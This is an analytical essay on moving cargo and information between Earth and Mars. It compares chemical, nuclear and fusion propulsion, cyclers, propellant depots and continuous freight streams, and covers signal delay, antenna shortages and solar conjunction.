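Most cargo for an early industrial site could travel slowly. A steel beam does not deteriorate on the way, and if ships arrive in every window, the amount delivered matters more to the builders than the length of each trip. In the calculation by Maiwald and colleagues, the same Starship could land 179 tonnes on its most economical trip in 2033, and 100 tonnes on the 122-day trip. The economical trip took at most 180 days, so saving at most 58 days would reduce the payload by 79 tonnes.

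A much better engine would not remove this trade-off. With the fusion engine proposed in *Achieving the required mobility in the solar system through Direct Fusion Drive* (2020), which is also limited by power, payload and structure would make up 26% of the starting mass on a 123-day trip to Mars and 72% on a 350-day trip. According to Centauri Dreams, Robert Zubrin, a long-standing advocate of settling Mars, would keep crews on a six-month route even with far better engines. That route would bring the ship back to Earth if it failed to stop at Mars.

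Slow freight ties up money because somebody has paid for cargo they cannot use yet. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a 259-day trip instead of a 90-day one costs an extra 4.5% of the capital tied up. SpaceX's *Mars & Beyond* offers cargo delivery to the Martian surface for $100 million a tonne, from 2028 at the earliest. If fast delivery doubled that price, it would be worth paying for only if each tonne of cargo held up about $2.2 billion of capital. Steel beams would fall far below that threshold, but a one-tonne part needed to restart a $3 billion factory would exceed it, although the part would still have to wait for a launch window.

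The same reasoning applies to ore or water returning from an asteroid. Vergaaij, McInnes and Ceriotti (2021) compared rockets with solar sails, which are slow but need no propellant because sunlight pushes them. They ranked missions by net present value, which discounts each delivery more the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a cargo that arrives three years later is worth 25% less, so the slower ship has to bring a third more to match the faster one. A sail may well be able to do that. Copernical reports a comparison in which sails made a profit over a wider range of near-Earth orbits than chemical rockets, partly because the rockets had to use some of their cargo as propellant. Higher discount rates or longer trips would favour rockets more.

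### When early results are worth the propellant

A prototype has a different kind of value, because the next design depends on its results. Idle Words' *The Lunacy of Artemis* (2025) objects that a faster ship mostly exchanges travel time for a longer stay on Mars, because the planets set the length of a round trip. *Comparison of Four Space Propulsion Methods for Reducing Transfer Times* (2015) came to a similar result for astronauts, who have to wait on Mars for the return window. The same exchange seems to apply to a prototype that never comes back, but the longer stay gives it more time for testing before the next launch window opens on Earth.

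After a 259-day flight, about 17 months remain until the next ship can leave Earth, compared with nearly 23 months after a 90-day flight. If testing the first machine and building its successor take 20 months in total, the faster flight lets the successor leave one window, or 26 months, earlier. If they take 12 months, the successor can leave in the next window after either flight. Each machine then arrives five and a half months sooner with the faster flight, but successive machines still arrive 26 months apart.

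Fast ships can therefore be less useful when engineering is very fast, but they matter more when the test is long. With 90-day flights, Turyshev's 687-day test would end three days before the next window opened, and the successor could reach Mars 2.4 years after the first launch instead of 5.04. The successor would already have to be built when the test ended, and the test would have to show that it needed no changes.

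## Nuclear and fusion propulsion

The energy in the propellant limits how fast a chemical ship can travel, and the weight of the power plant limits an electric one. Nuclear energy could ease both limits, because splitting a kilogram of uranium releases several million times as much heat as burning a kilogram of rocket fuel. But engineers have to turn that heat into thrust without melting the engine or making it too heavy.

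### A reactor that heats hydrogen

A nuclear thermal engine pumps liquid hydrogen through a hot reactor and lets the gas expand out of a nozzle. Hydrogen has the lightest molecules of any gas, so at the same temperature it leaves the engine much faster than a chemical rocket's exhaust. *Space Nuclear Propulsion for Human Mars Exploration* (National Academies, 2021) puts the hydrogen temperature needed for a specific impulse of 900 seconds at about 2,700 kelvin, which is almost 1,000 degrees above the melting point of steel.

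The heat leaves with the exhaust, so the engine needs no generator or large radiators and is very powerful for its weight. The United States developed one called NERVA in the 1960s. Amazing Stories' *Nuclear Rockets* gives it a thrust of about 267 kilonewtons and a specific impulse of 869 seconds, equivalent to 1,100 megawatts of exhaust power. Even if the complete engine weighed 20 tonnes, its specific power would be over 50,000 watts per kilogram, hundreds of times that of today's electric ships.

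NASA's reference plan for a crewed ship of this type takes 174 days to reach Mars, according to slides from the engine company Ad Astra published by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, but the ship could go faster. Kingdon's 90-day trip takes 1,560 tonnes of propellant with Starship's chemical engines. An equally heavy ship with a specific impulse of 900 seconds would need about 300 tonnes, less than Starship needs for the 259-day trip. The real saving would be smaller, because the reactor adds weight and hydrogen is bulky. Three hundred tonnes of hydrogen fill 4,200 cubic metres, and the crew must keep the braking propellant at 20 kelvin until they reach Mars.

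The fuel is the part most likely to fail first. NERVA's fuel was mostly graphite, which hot hydrogen corrodes, so the engineers coated it with metal carbides. In 1962, the flowing hydrogen set off vibrations that broke up one reactor core, and pieces of fuel flew out with the exhaust. *A Review of the Los Alamos Effort* (Durham, Kirk and Bold) describes how the laboratory worked through such problems. By 1968, the laboratory's engineers could run the largest test reactor, Phoebus 2A, for 32 minutes, 12 of them at about 4,100 megawatts. The government ended the programme in 1973.

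Nobody has run a nuclear thermal engine in space. The National Academies found that the old ground tests did not fully cover what a flight engine needs, and that the United States no longer had adequate facilities to repeat them. An engine for a Mars mission would have to heat up within about a minute, and the spacecraft would have to store hydrogen for months with little loss. More recent work has concentrated on reactor fuel. NEI Magazine's *NASA tests nuclear space tech* reports that General Atomics exposed fuel samples to flowing hydrogen in 2025 and heated them six times to a peak of 2,600 kelvin. Exhaust speed grows with the square root of temperature, and hydrogen at 2,600 kelvin would give a specific impulse of about 880 seconds.

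#### The end of DRACO

The latest American attempt to fly such an engine ended in 2025. NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had started the DRACO project in 2023 and hoped to launch by 2027. They planned not to start the reactor until it was in space, which would have simplified testing. Scientific American's *Can NASA launch a nuclear mission to Mars by 2028?* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Department of Energy added a requirement for ground tests, which would have taken years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

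The Space Review's *Making a new case for space nuclear power* reports other reasons given by DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry. He said SpaceX had made launches so much cheaper that saving propellant no longer seemed worth the development cost. He also said that nuclear electric engines now looked like the better long-term choice, and that the project had probably underestimated how hard it would be to launch a reactor.

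Cheap launches weaken the case for any efficient engine on slow freight routes, where a company can buy more propellant instead. They help much less with very fast trips, for which a chemical ship needs far more propellant. A successful DRACO flight would not have settled whether a larger engine could take people to Mars. The National Academies had concluded that small flight tests could not replace ground tests of a full-size engine.

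### A reactor that makes electricity

In a nuclear electric ship, the reactor heats a gas that drives a turbine and generator. The electricity strips electrons from atoms of another gas, usually xenon, and accelerates the charged atoms out of a thruster. This gives a specific impulse of several thousand seconds but very little thrust.

NASA plans to fly the first such ship beyond Earth orbit in late 2028. NASA's *Space Reactor-1 Freedom* describes a 12-tonne craft whose reactor system produces 20 kilowatts of electricity. At Turyshev's ratio of 44 newtons per megawatt, 20 kilowatts would produce 0.9 newtons of thrust, about the weight of a small apple. A month of continuous thrust would change the craft's speed by about 0.2 km/s.

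The engine will therefore do little to get SR-1 Freedom to Mars quickly. A rocket will put the craft on a path out of Earth's gravity. The reactor will then start, run for a while and shut down. Solar arrays will take over for the cruise, according to Jspace News' *SR-1 Freedom review settles a shorter reactor boom* (2026). The spacecraft body alone can generate 48 kilowatts, more than twice the reactor's output. At Mars the craft will release SkyFall, a capsule with three small helicopters, and restart the reactor. NEI Magazine gives the flight time as one year, longer than a Hohmann transfer, and the estimated cost as $2.1 billion.

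Engineers settled much of the design at a review in October 2026. They improved the shielding and saved weight by shortening the boom that holds the reactor away from the rest of the craft. In late November they had not yet decided how long the reactor would run, how much power it would produce or how many radiator panels it needed. NASA had awarded contracts for the turbine and cooling systems, including one for $39.3 million to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

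Two years is very little time for that much work. The spacecraft body comes from a cancelled lunar station, but nobody had built the reactor when NASA announced the mission in March 2026. Philip Metzger of the Florida Space Institute nevertheless called the technology "very doable" (*Media Monitor*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). Brown (2026) points out in *NASA plans to send a working nuclear reactor toward Mars* that the launch window makes even a short delay serious. A craft that missed December 2028 would have to wait until early 2031.

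Andrew Higgins, an aerospace engineer at McGill University, told Scientific American that the payload and the engine are a poor match. Nuclear electric propulsion makes sense for a trip to Neptune, during which a ship can thrust for years, but Mars is too close for the ship to build up much speed, and solar power works better that near the Sun. Higgins thinks the flight may be a good test of a reactor but "won't contribute to shortening a mission or bringing more payload". A critic quoted in *'A shotgun marriage'* (David, 2026) makes a similar complaint.

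Those objections are fair, but a test flight can be useful without being fast. SR-1 Freedom could show that a reactor starts reliably in deep space, that its turbine and radiators work without gravity, and that electronics survive beside it. It would also take a reactor through launch approval. It can't show that anyone can build a light plant of many megawatts, and even one megawatt is 50 times SR-1's power. The National Academies judged that small test flights would leave many of a Mars ship's risks unresolved. In *Weighing the Future*, a 2025 report for Idaho National Laboratory, Bhavya Lal and Roger Myers warn that a small demonstration may look underwhelming. A demonstration of 100 to 500 kilowatts would be useful immediately, but it would need a new reactor and a heavy rocket.

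Waste heat is one of the hardest parts of scaling up. Suppose a ship's plant converts a quarter of its reactor's heat into 40 megawatts of electricity. The other 120 megawatts must leave through radiators, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. Panels at 550 kelvin shed about 10 kilowatts per square metre, counting both sides, so the ship would need 12,000 square metres of panels, more than one and a half football pitches. Hotter panels could be much smaller, but they would reduce the share of heat that the turbine converts or require a hotter reactor.

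### The 39-day trip

The best-known claim for a fast electric ship is that it could reach Mars in 39 days. It comes from Franklin Chang Díaz, a former astronaut who founded Ad Astra to develop VASIMR, an engine that heats gas with radio waves and steers it with magnets. The Space Review's *VASIMR* gives the assumptions as 200 megawatts of power, a ship of about 600 tonnes and a power plant that produces 1,000 watts per kilogram. A news report, *Plasma Rocket Could Travel to Mars in 39 Days* (2009), mentioned 10 to 20 megawatts, a tenth or less of that power.

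Robert Zubrin, the Mars settlement advocate, attacked the claim in SpaceNews in 2011. The Soviet Topaz reactor had produced about 10 watts per kilogram. At 50 watts per kilogram, which Zubrin considered generous, the same 200-megawatt ship would weigh 7,700 tonnes, more than half of it power plant, and would take six months.

A rough check supports Zubrin's conclusion but not the full six months. Chang Díaz's ship has 333 watts per kilogram of total mass, about 13 times as much as the 26 in Zubrin's version. Under the cube-root rule for power-limited ships, the 39-day trip would take Zubrin's version about 90 days. The rule leaves out the Sun's gravity and the spiral away from Earth, so the trip would probably take between 90 days and six months.

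Ad Astra does not dispute how much power the trip needs. Its scientist Tim Glover said in *New Rocket Engine Could Reach Mars in 40 Days* that the plant would have to produce a kilowatt per kilogram. The disagreement is over whether anyone can build such a plant. The company's later designs need less power per kilogram. The slides published by UNOOSA give 76 days for a 30-megawatt ship with a plant of 500 watts per kilogram. *VASIMR® Mars Mission Concept* (Chang Díaz, 2023) gives 89 days at 40 megawatts and 250 to 500 watts per kilogram.

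Besides its power plant, the 89-day ship depends on a lander that could survive entering the Martian atmosphere at 10 km/s, slightly faster than Starship would be going before its braking burn on Kingdon's 90-day trip.

### Fusion drives

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In a direct fusion drive, magnets hold a plasma, which is an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, and some of it escapes through a magnetic nozzle. This turns part of the energy into thrust without a turbine.

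The best-documented design comes from Samuel Cohen's group at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and the company Princeton Satellite Systems. In 2014 they described a one-megawatt engine with a calculated thrust of 40 newtons, specific impulse of about 5,800 seconds and specific power of 180 watts per kilogram. This would improve on present power plants, but not radically. The engine would shorten the 191-day example trip to 157 days.

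The Princeton engine would burn deuterium and helium-3, which release fewer damaging neutrons than the usual mixture of deuterium and tritium. But they must be several times hotter to fuse well, and helium-3 is very scarce on Earth.

Company announcements about fusion engines often concern plasma, which is much easier to make than power and is found even in neon signs. Cohen's group has formed plasmas of the right shape in small machines and heated them, but only to temperatures far below those the engine would need. Even a machine that produces a lot of fusion may consume more energy than it releases. In 1997 the JET reactor in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power while its heaters put 24 megawatts into the plasma.

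In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California produced more fusion energy than its lasers delivered, releasing 3.15 megajoules from a fuel capsule with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. However, the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot, and the facility fills a building the size of a stadium. A ship's fusion engine would have to produce more energy than it uses for months and still be light enough to fly.

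Two companies are working on fusion engines. Pulsar Fusion in Britain presented a fusion tug called Sunbird in 2025 and said it could halve the trip to Mars. Helicity Space in California plans to merge jets of plasma and squeeze them in pulses. Neither had demonstrated net power when it announced its design, so their trip times are goals, whereas a fission ship would build on a type of reactor that is known to work.

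### How fast a ship must be to ignore the window

A better engine widens the launch window. Chang Díaz's slides show windows of several weeks for an electric ship and only days for a nuclear thermal one, though these are a company's figures for its own product. A ship would have to be much faster to make the window irrelevant.

Earth's motion brings cargo still on the ground closer to Mars for part of each synodic period. The distance shrinks by at most 1.2 million kilometres a day, or 14 km/s, which is Earth's distance from the Sun multiplied by the angular rate at which Earth gains on Mars. Roughly, a ship that averages more than 14 km/s towards Mars will always arrive sooner if it leaves at once than if it waits.

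At 17 km/s, the ship could leave on the worst possible date, with Mars 378 million kilometres away on the far side of the Sun, and still arrive in 259 days, the time a Hohmann transfer takes when the ship leaves on the best date. The table gives the specific power needed for this trip and for two faster ones. As in the 191-day example, propellant makes up half of the ship's starting mass and the power plant makes up 30%.

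| Trip when Mars is farthest | Trip when Mars is closest | Average speed on the longer trip | Specific power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 259 days | 91 days | 17 km/s | 250 W/kg |
| 180 days | 63 days | 24 km/s | 760 W/kg |
| 90 days | 32 days | 49 km/s | 6,100 W/kg |

These figures ignore the Sun's gravity, the detour round the Sun and the planets' motion, so a real ship would probably need somewhat more power per kilogram. The figure in the first row is only three or four times the 67 to 79 watts per kilogram of present designs, and it falls within the range that Ad Astra now assumes. The figure in the last row is far beyond any of the fission or fusion designs described above.

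Despite their enormous power, nuclear thermal engines can't carry a ship 378 million kilometres in 259 days. A ship that burns briefly and coasts would need about 17 km/s at the start and another 17 km/s to stop. At a specific impulse of 900 seconds, it would have to start out 46 times as heavy as it finished.

An electric ship from the first row would shorten each round of development on Mars from 26 months to between 9 and 14.5, depending on the date, if each machine needed half a year of testing and its successor was ready within days. With even faster ships, the test would usually take longer than the flight, so further increases in speed would bring smaller gains.

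Freight companies would still prefer some departure dates to others. If a ship uses half its starting mass as propellant to reach Mars in 259 days at the worst time, the same calculation gives only about 4% at the best time. Companies would hold steel beams for a date that requires less propellant, but they could send an urgent spare part immediately, an option no present ship offers.

### What AI could hurry along

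AI could speed up the design of reactors, turbines and radiators, and simulate many more versions than human engineers have time for. It might also shorten the safety analysis that regulators require. The National Academies recommended heavy investment in simulation for both kinds of fission engine, but always together with full-scale hardware tests.

Tests of nuclear thermal engines can be short because the engine fires only briefly on each trip. A laboratory could heat a new fuel and begin studying the damage soon after, but a full engine test has to wait until someone builds a site that can contain radioactive exhaust. Nuclear electric plants need longer tests because they have to work for years, and some kinds of wear take years to appear. Engineers can, however, test the parts separately and run many copies at once. Fusion researchers still have to show that a small machine can produce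 net power, and each new idea may require a new machine.

The United States has spent nearly $20 billion on space nuclear programmes but has put only one reactor in orbit, in 1965. Engineering may not have been the main obstacle. Lal told an audience in Washington that the country had the physics, the funding and the people but lacked missions that needed a reactor. If Lal is right, an industry on Mars that urgently needed spare parts might have saved the earlier programmes, but better designers would not have.

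In 2021 the National Academies thought an aggressive programme could have a nuclear thermal ship ready for a crewed Mars mission in 2039, but were unsure whether a nuclear electric ship could be ready by then. AI might speed up the development of both. However, the Academies wanted the engines proven on cargo flights to Mars before any crew relied on them, and those flights would have to wait for launch windows.

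## Cyclers, depots and continuous cargo routes

A company can send more freight to Mars without faster ships by setting up a permanent transport system. Engineers have proposed habitats that cycle continuously between the two planets, propellant depots in Earth orbit, and long lines of slow freighters. These could greatly increase throughput, but they do little to reduce latency.

### Habitats that never stop

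A cycler is a spacecraft on an orbit round the Sun that repeatedly passes Earth and Mars without stopping at either. The Apollo 11 astronaut Buzz Aldrin proposed the best-known version in 1985. *Cycler orbit between Earth and Mars* (Byrnes, Longuski and Aldrin, 1993) describes an orbit that needs only moderate burns at irregular intervals.

The Aldrin cycler reaches Mars 146 days after passing Earth. It continues out to 2.23 times Earth's distance from the Sun, spends about 16 months beyond Mars's orbit, and takes another 146 days to travel from Mars's orbit to Earth's. It meets Earth again after one synodic period, about 49 degrees further round the Sun than last time, so its orbit must rotate by the same angle before the next lap.

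As the cycler flies past Earth, the planet's gravity provides most of the turn its path needs. To get the whole turn from gravity, the vehicle would have to pass about 1,700 km below the ground, so its engine must supply the rest. Chen, Landau and colleagues, in *Preliminary Analysis and Design of Powered Earth-Mars Cycling Trajectories*, put the burns at about 0.54 km/s per synodic period. An electric engine with a specific impulse of 3,000 seconds could make those burns with propellant equal to 2% of the vehicle's mass.

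Passengers board from a small craft called a taxi, which has to catch the cycler as it passes. *Earth-Mars cyclers for a sustainable human exploration of Mars* (Pelle, Gargioli and colleagues, 2019) describes a cycler that approaches Earth at 6.5 km/s and Mars at 9.75 km/s, before either planet's gravity speeds it up. These figures assume the planets' orbits are circular; on their real orbits, the speed at Mars varies from about 7 to 12 km/s. At Mars the passengers leave by taxi and enter the atmosphere, while the cycler flies on. A second cycler, on the mirror image of the first one's orbit, provides the short trip home.

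The trip home takes the most propellant because a taxi must climb from Mars and match the cycler's speed. Chen, Okutsu and colleagues calculated in *Low-Thrust Aldrin Cycler with Reduced Encounter Velocities* (2006) that taxis at Mars would use 703 tonnes of propellant over 15 years. They would need 589 tonnes less if the cycler used an electric engine to slow every encounter at Mars to 5 km/s. The saving is larger if the propellant comes from Earth, because shipping it to Mars takes additional propellant. In that case, the mass needed in low Earth orbit would fall from 13,359 tonnes to 3,380.

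Other cyclers pass the planets more slowly but need more vehicles. One that Pelle and colleagues list passes Earth at 4.0 km/s and Mars at 3.9 km/s, and Earth's gravity alone can redirect it. Its short leg takes 179 days. But its pattern repeats only every six synodic periods, so serving both directions at every window would take 12 vehicles instead of two. A compromise called S1L1 repeats every two synodic periods and needs four. Florida Tech's *University Study May Lead to Multiple Mars Cyclers* gives S1L1's short leg as 154 days and the return on the same vehicle as almost 900 days. The Florida Tech researchers assumed that each vehicle would operate for 30 years and found that the investment makes sense only for a campaign lasting decades.

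The extra vehicles do not add launch windows, so a passenger who misses one still has to wait for the next. A cycler also allows less delay than an ordinary ship, which can leave a few days late.

### Why cyclers save little on freight

A cycler saves propellant on whatever stays aboard between trips. In their powered-cycler study, Chen and colleagues assumed 15 tonnes of people and goods per trip, plus 30 tonnes of shielding, structure and furniture. If Mars supplies some of the propellant, launching those 30 tonnes again for every trip would take about 121 tonnes of propellant per tonne transported, compared with 61 for a cycler. If all the propellant comes from Earth, the figures are 202 and 175, and a vehicle that parks in Mars orbit would need slightly less than either.

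Steel beams don't need the furniture or thick radiation shielding that a cycler provides. They must reach the cycler's speed to board it, and at that speed they would coast to Mars without it. Joining an Aldrin cycler from low Earth orbit takes about 5.0 km/s, compared with 3.6 km/s for a Hohmann transfer. With Starship's engines, each tonne of ship and cargo would need about 2.8 tonnes of propellant instead of 1.6. The beams would then enter the Martian atmosphere at almost 11 km/s, faster than on Kingdon's 90-day trip before its braking burn. Even the less demanding 12-vehicle cycler needs 3.9 km/s at departure.

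Rogers, Hughes and colleagues (2012) calculated in *Preliminary Analysis of Establishing Cycler Trajectories Between Earth and Mars* that placing a 70-tonne cycler in Aldrin's orbit takes 118 to 125 tonnes of propellant, after three or four years on preliminary orbits that use Earth's gravity to save fuel. They point out that settlers who never return need only the outbound vehicles, which halves the fleet. A company moving people to Mars for decades might well recover the cost of setting up cyclers, but one moving mostly freight probably would not.

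### Propellant waiting in orbit

Depots help freight much more. Each of Kingdon's cargo ships takes on four 100-tonne tanker loads in Earth orbit, so a hundred such ships would need 500 launches, including their own. Fitting all of them into a two-week window would require 36 launches a day.

With a depot in orbit, tankers can fly throughout the 26 months between windows. The cargo ships fill up at the depot and leave together when the window opens. The same 500 launches would average about two every three days, roughly the rate at which SpaceX was launching Falcon 9 in late 2024. Scientific American (2026) reports that the third version of Starship is designed to lift up to 150 tonnes, so using it as the tanker would reduce the total to about 370 launches.

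A depot also gives engineers more time to finish the cargo. In this example, four of every five launches carry only propellant, which can go up early because changes to the drill design do not affect it. The ships carrying the drills can launch in the last weeks before the window, instead of waiting in space for a year as ESCAPADE did.

The main problem with waiting is boil-off. Liquid oxygen and methane are very cold, liquid hydrogen is colder still, and sunlight slowly turns them to gas. Chen and colleagues assumed in one case that 15% of a supply of hydrogen and oxygen would boil away before use. Rogers and colleagues ruled out hydrogen for burns years after launch. If tankers fill a depot steadily for 26 months and it loses 0.1% of its contents a day, almost a third of the propellant is gone by the time the ships leave, and supplying them with 400 tanker loads takes about 580 flights.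 To keep the loss to 15%, the depot would have to lose less than 0.05% a day.

Nobody yet knows how many flights a real mission will need. *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space* (Werner, 2026) gives 22 refuellings for a trip to the Moon. A Moon lander needs more propellant than a Mars freighter because the Moon has no atmosphere to slow it down. *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026) reports that the number for NASA's Artemis IV landing is unknown and that Starship would refuel in two separate orbits. At one refill every six days, the target Turyshev cites, 22 refuellings would take more than four months, with propellant boiling off throughout.

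The technology is at an early stage. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) notes that spacecraft have transferred conventional propellants in orbit since 1978, but nobody has docked two giant ships and moved hundreds of tonnes of supercold liquid between them. Starship has moved several tonnes of oxygen between its own tanks. Wall's *Starship just reached orbit for the 1st time* (2026) reports that it first reached orbit only in September 2026.

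The first propellant transfer between two Starships seems to have slipped. In May, SpaceX planned to start refuelling tests before the end of the year (Spaceflight Now, 2026), but the launch listing *Propellant Transfer Demonstration (Chaser)* now gives early 2027. Two Starships would launch three to four weeks apart and dock, and one would transfer more than 10 tonnes of oxygen to the other. A single cargo ship for Mars needs about 40 times as much propellant. But because the tests take place in low Earth orbit, SpaceX can try again as soon as another pair of ships is ready.

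### A delivery every month

An electric freighter bound for Mars moves outward slowly and can coast near Earth's orbit or Mars's on the way, using little propellant. Ships that leave Earth together can therefore arrive at different times. Suppose a freighter's quickest trip takes 12 months from the best departure date. If the owner allows 24 months, the ship can leave on that date and spend the spare year coasting near Mars's orbit, or leave up to a year earlier and spend it near Earth's. Each spare month widens the launch window by about a month. With 26 spare months, the ship can leave at any time, but the trip then takes more than three years.

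This makes a steady service possible. If 26 freighters leave in the same window, they could arrive one a month, the first after 12 months and the last after 37. The average trip would take about two years. The first ship from the next window would arrive a month after the last of these, so the builders on Mars would receive a load every month.

Low-energy routes give ships without electric engines some of the same freedom. *Earth–Mars Transfers with Ballistic Capture* (2014) describes a route in which the ship aims for a point near Mars's orbit but several million kilometres from the planet, makes a burn there, and then drifts until Mars's gravity captures it. Planners can choose among many such points, which makes the launch date more flexible, but the long drift lengthens the flight.

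Electric freighters can't land, so they need a lander at their destination. *Minimum-Time Earth-to-Mars Interplanetary Orbit Transfer Using Adaptive Gaussian Quadrature Collocation* (2020) found that a low-thrust ship would take 18 days to settle into a high orbit round Mars. One reusable lander could bring down a load every month, whereas 26 loads arriving within a few weeks would need many landers, which would then sit idle for two years.

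The spare months in flight serve as storage. A warehouse on Mars would do the same job for the builders, who could receive 26 loads at once after an ordinary 259-day flight and open one a month. The slow stream is worthwhile if it saves enough on propellant and landers to pay for the extra ships.

### Old designs in flight

The effect on learning is easiest to see if every flight takes exactly two years and one load leaves each month, although this would require somewhat stronger engines. Each 20-tonne load contains a machine for digging ice. The first arrives in month 24. After that, the site receives 240 tonnes a year, as much as if the trip took a week, and 24 loads are always on the way. Turyshev's settlement of 1,000 people would need 1,529 loads. Delivering them over ten years would take about 13 departures a month, with about 300 loads in flight at any time.

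Now suppose the first digger's main bearing fails after a month of work. Engineers on Earth learn of it within minutes, and by month 26 they have built a digger with a better bearing. By the time it leaves, 26 diggers with the bad bearing have already left Earth, and they keep arriving until month 49. The improved digger reaches Mars in month 50.

If AI had cut the redesign and rebuilding from a month to a day, the better digger could have left in month 25 and arrived in month 49. Sending ten diggers a month would not have made it arrive any sooner, and would have put 260 bad bearings on the route instead of 26. If each generation has to wait for results from the last, the fifth reaches Mars after almost 11 years, whether one or ten diggers leave each month.

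On average, the direct route delivers an improved machine only slightly sooner than the stream. A machine that is ready on a random date waits an average of 13 months for a launch window and then flies for 8.5 months, a total of 21.5 months. The total can be as short as 8.5 months or as long as about 34. The stream always takes 24 months. Its constant departures remove the wait for a window, but its flight is 15.5 months longer.

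At SpaceX's advertised $100 million a tonne, delivering the 26 faulty diggers would cost $52 billion. The company would not have to lose all of that. If a replacement bearing weighs 50 kg, a set for all 26 weighs 1.3 tonnes. If a launch window is open in month 26, a direct ship could deliver the set around month 35, well before the first improved digger arrives. A company might therefore send most of its freight slowly and reserve some space on fast ships for repair parts.

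Steel plate, wire and standard motors hardly go out of date, because they are useful in many designs. A workshop on Mars could cut the plate to a drawing sent from Earth the same day. The more of a machine the workshop can make, the less of its design has to be settled two years ahead.

A cautious company could send one digger and hold back the rest until it had worked for a month. This would avoid sending more diggers with the same fault, but if the design was good, the second digger would arrive in month 49 instead of month 25. If gaining those two years is worth as much as the diggers at risk, sending them early is worthwhile whenever the design is more likely to work than to fail. If automated factories and cheap launches cut the cost of the diggers and their delivery to a quarter, any chance of success above one in five would be enough.

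## Signal delay, solar blackouts and bandwidth

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, 299,792 km/s, so they take 1.3 seconds to cover the 384,400 km between the Moon and Earth. Mars is between 54.6 million and 400 million km from Earth, according to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*, so a signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, or about 14 on average. Light takes 8.3 minutes to travel from the Sun to Earth, a distance called an astronomical unit (AU). A main-belt asteroid can be 3.7 AU from Earth, which makes the delay 31 minutes.

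A message from Mars usually spends much longer waiting for a relay or an antenna than travelling, and engineers can shorten those waits.

### From fault to answer

Mars rovers send their scientific data through orbiters. A rover can transmit straight to Earth, but its small radio is very slow over that distance, and Earth is below its horizon for about 12 hours a day. An orbiter has a larger antenna, more power and more regular contact with Earth, but a low orbiter is within the rover's reach for only minutes at a time. According to NASA, the three orbiters that regularly carry rover data use a combined three to eight passes a day.

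If a machine on Mars breaks down at a random moment and an orbiter passes every four hours, the fault report waits an average of two hours for a pass. Some orbiters finish collecting data before they turn their antennas to Earth, and a low orbiter can spend up to 40 minutes of each two-hour orbit behind Mars (Voss, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2026, *Recommendation for the Next-Generation Mars Relay Orbiter*). If these delays add half an hour, the report reaches Earth about two and three-quarter hours after the fault. A short command can go directly from Earth to the machine, provided that Earth is in its sky and an antenna is free. Even if an AI on Earth found the remedy at once, the command would arrive about three hours after the fault, and the signals' travel time between the planets would account for only 28 minutes of that.

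At three hours a step, a 1,000-step test would take four months, compared with at most about one month if the signal's travel time were the only delay. Operators of current rovers avoid most of this waiting by sending many instructions at once.

A relay that stayed above the site would remove most of the remaining gaps in contact. An orbiter 17,000 km above Mars's equator circles the planet once per Martian day, so it stays in view of a machine below. Mars would block its view of Earth for at most about 80 minutes a day. But Voss and colleagues recommend a much lower orbit for the next relay, because data rates from 17,000 km would be about a thousand times lower and near-global coverage would take three or four spacecraft. A company with a single site would not need global coverage, and it could raise the data rate by building a larger antenna there than a rover can carry.

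### Too few antennas on Earth

Most of NASA's distant spacecraft depend on the Deep Space Network, which has large dish antennas in California, Spain and Australia. The sites are about a third of the way round the world from one another, so a spacecraft that sets at one is already in view of the next. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Deep Space Network* (2023) found that missions at times wanted 40% more antenna time than the network could supply, and projected that this excess demand would reach about 50% by the 2030s. At least seven times in 21 months, the team running the Perseverance rover could not get the data it needed to plan the next move and had to wait for another opening.

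Crewed flights take priority, and lunar missions use a lot of antenna time. Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight to the Moon, used more than 900 hours in 25 days, nearly as much as two antennas can provide. Other mission managers negotiate their shares months in advance, according to the Office's later article, *Revitalizing the Deep Space Network to Support NASA's Growing Space Exploration Program*. Scheduling that far ahead suits a rover's routine operations better than a factory's unexpected breakdowns.

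In September 2025, operators turned the network's 70-metre dish in California too far and damaged it. NASA (2026) expects it to return to service in October 2028, after repairs and planned upgrades, and reports that the other antennas are meeting all needs. A new 34-metre dish began operating at the same site in August 2026, six and a half years after construction started. NASA (2026) expects to complete the programme's sixth and last new antenna in 2029.

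Much of this shortage is due to a lack of money. SpaceNews reported in 2023 that the network's annual budget had fallen from $250 million to $200 million since 2010. The auditors put the full cost of the expansion at $706 million, while SpaceX's advertised price for landing a 20-tonne load on Mars is $2 billion. An industry that could pay for the cargo could also afford its own antennas. It would build them on Earth, so launch windows would not delay the work.

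### Two weeks behind the Sun

About every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth. Around this solar conjunction, radio signals between the two planets cross the corona, the Sun's outer atmosphere. The corona is a plasma whose free electrons change the speed of radio waves. Because the plasma is uneven and constantly moving, the signal's strength and timing fluctuate, and a receiver may misread some bits. *For Moratorium on Sending Commands to Mars, Blame the Sun*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, notes that this interference happens even when Mars is not directly behind the Sun, because the corona extends far beyond the visible disc.

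Gaps in the data from Mars do little harm, since a spacecraft can send the missing part again. A damaged command is more dangerous because a spacecraft might act on it, as NASA's *Mars in a Minute* explains, so mission teams temporarily stop sending commands. In 2015 the pause lasted from about 7 to 21 June, when Mars was within two degrees of the Sun, according to JPL's *Mars Missions to Pause Commanding in June, Due to Sun* (2015).

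The length of the pause depends on the planets' motion. Near conjunction, Mars moves about 0.28 degrees a day relative to the Sun, so it takes about 14 days to pass from two degrees on one side of the Sun to two degrees on the other. The Sun's disc is about half a degree wide, and Mars can spend nearly two days behind it. In 2023, NASA expected to hear nothing for two days, according to JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low*. The period of caution varies; the general pause lasted 11 days in 2019, while Scientific American's *NASA's Mars mission MAVEN is lost forever* (2026) dates the latest conjunction from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026.

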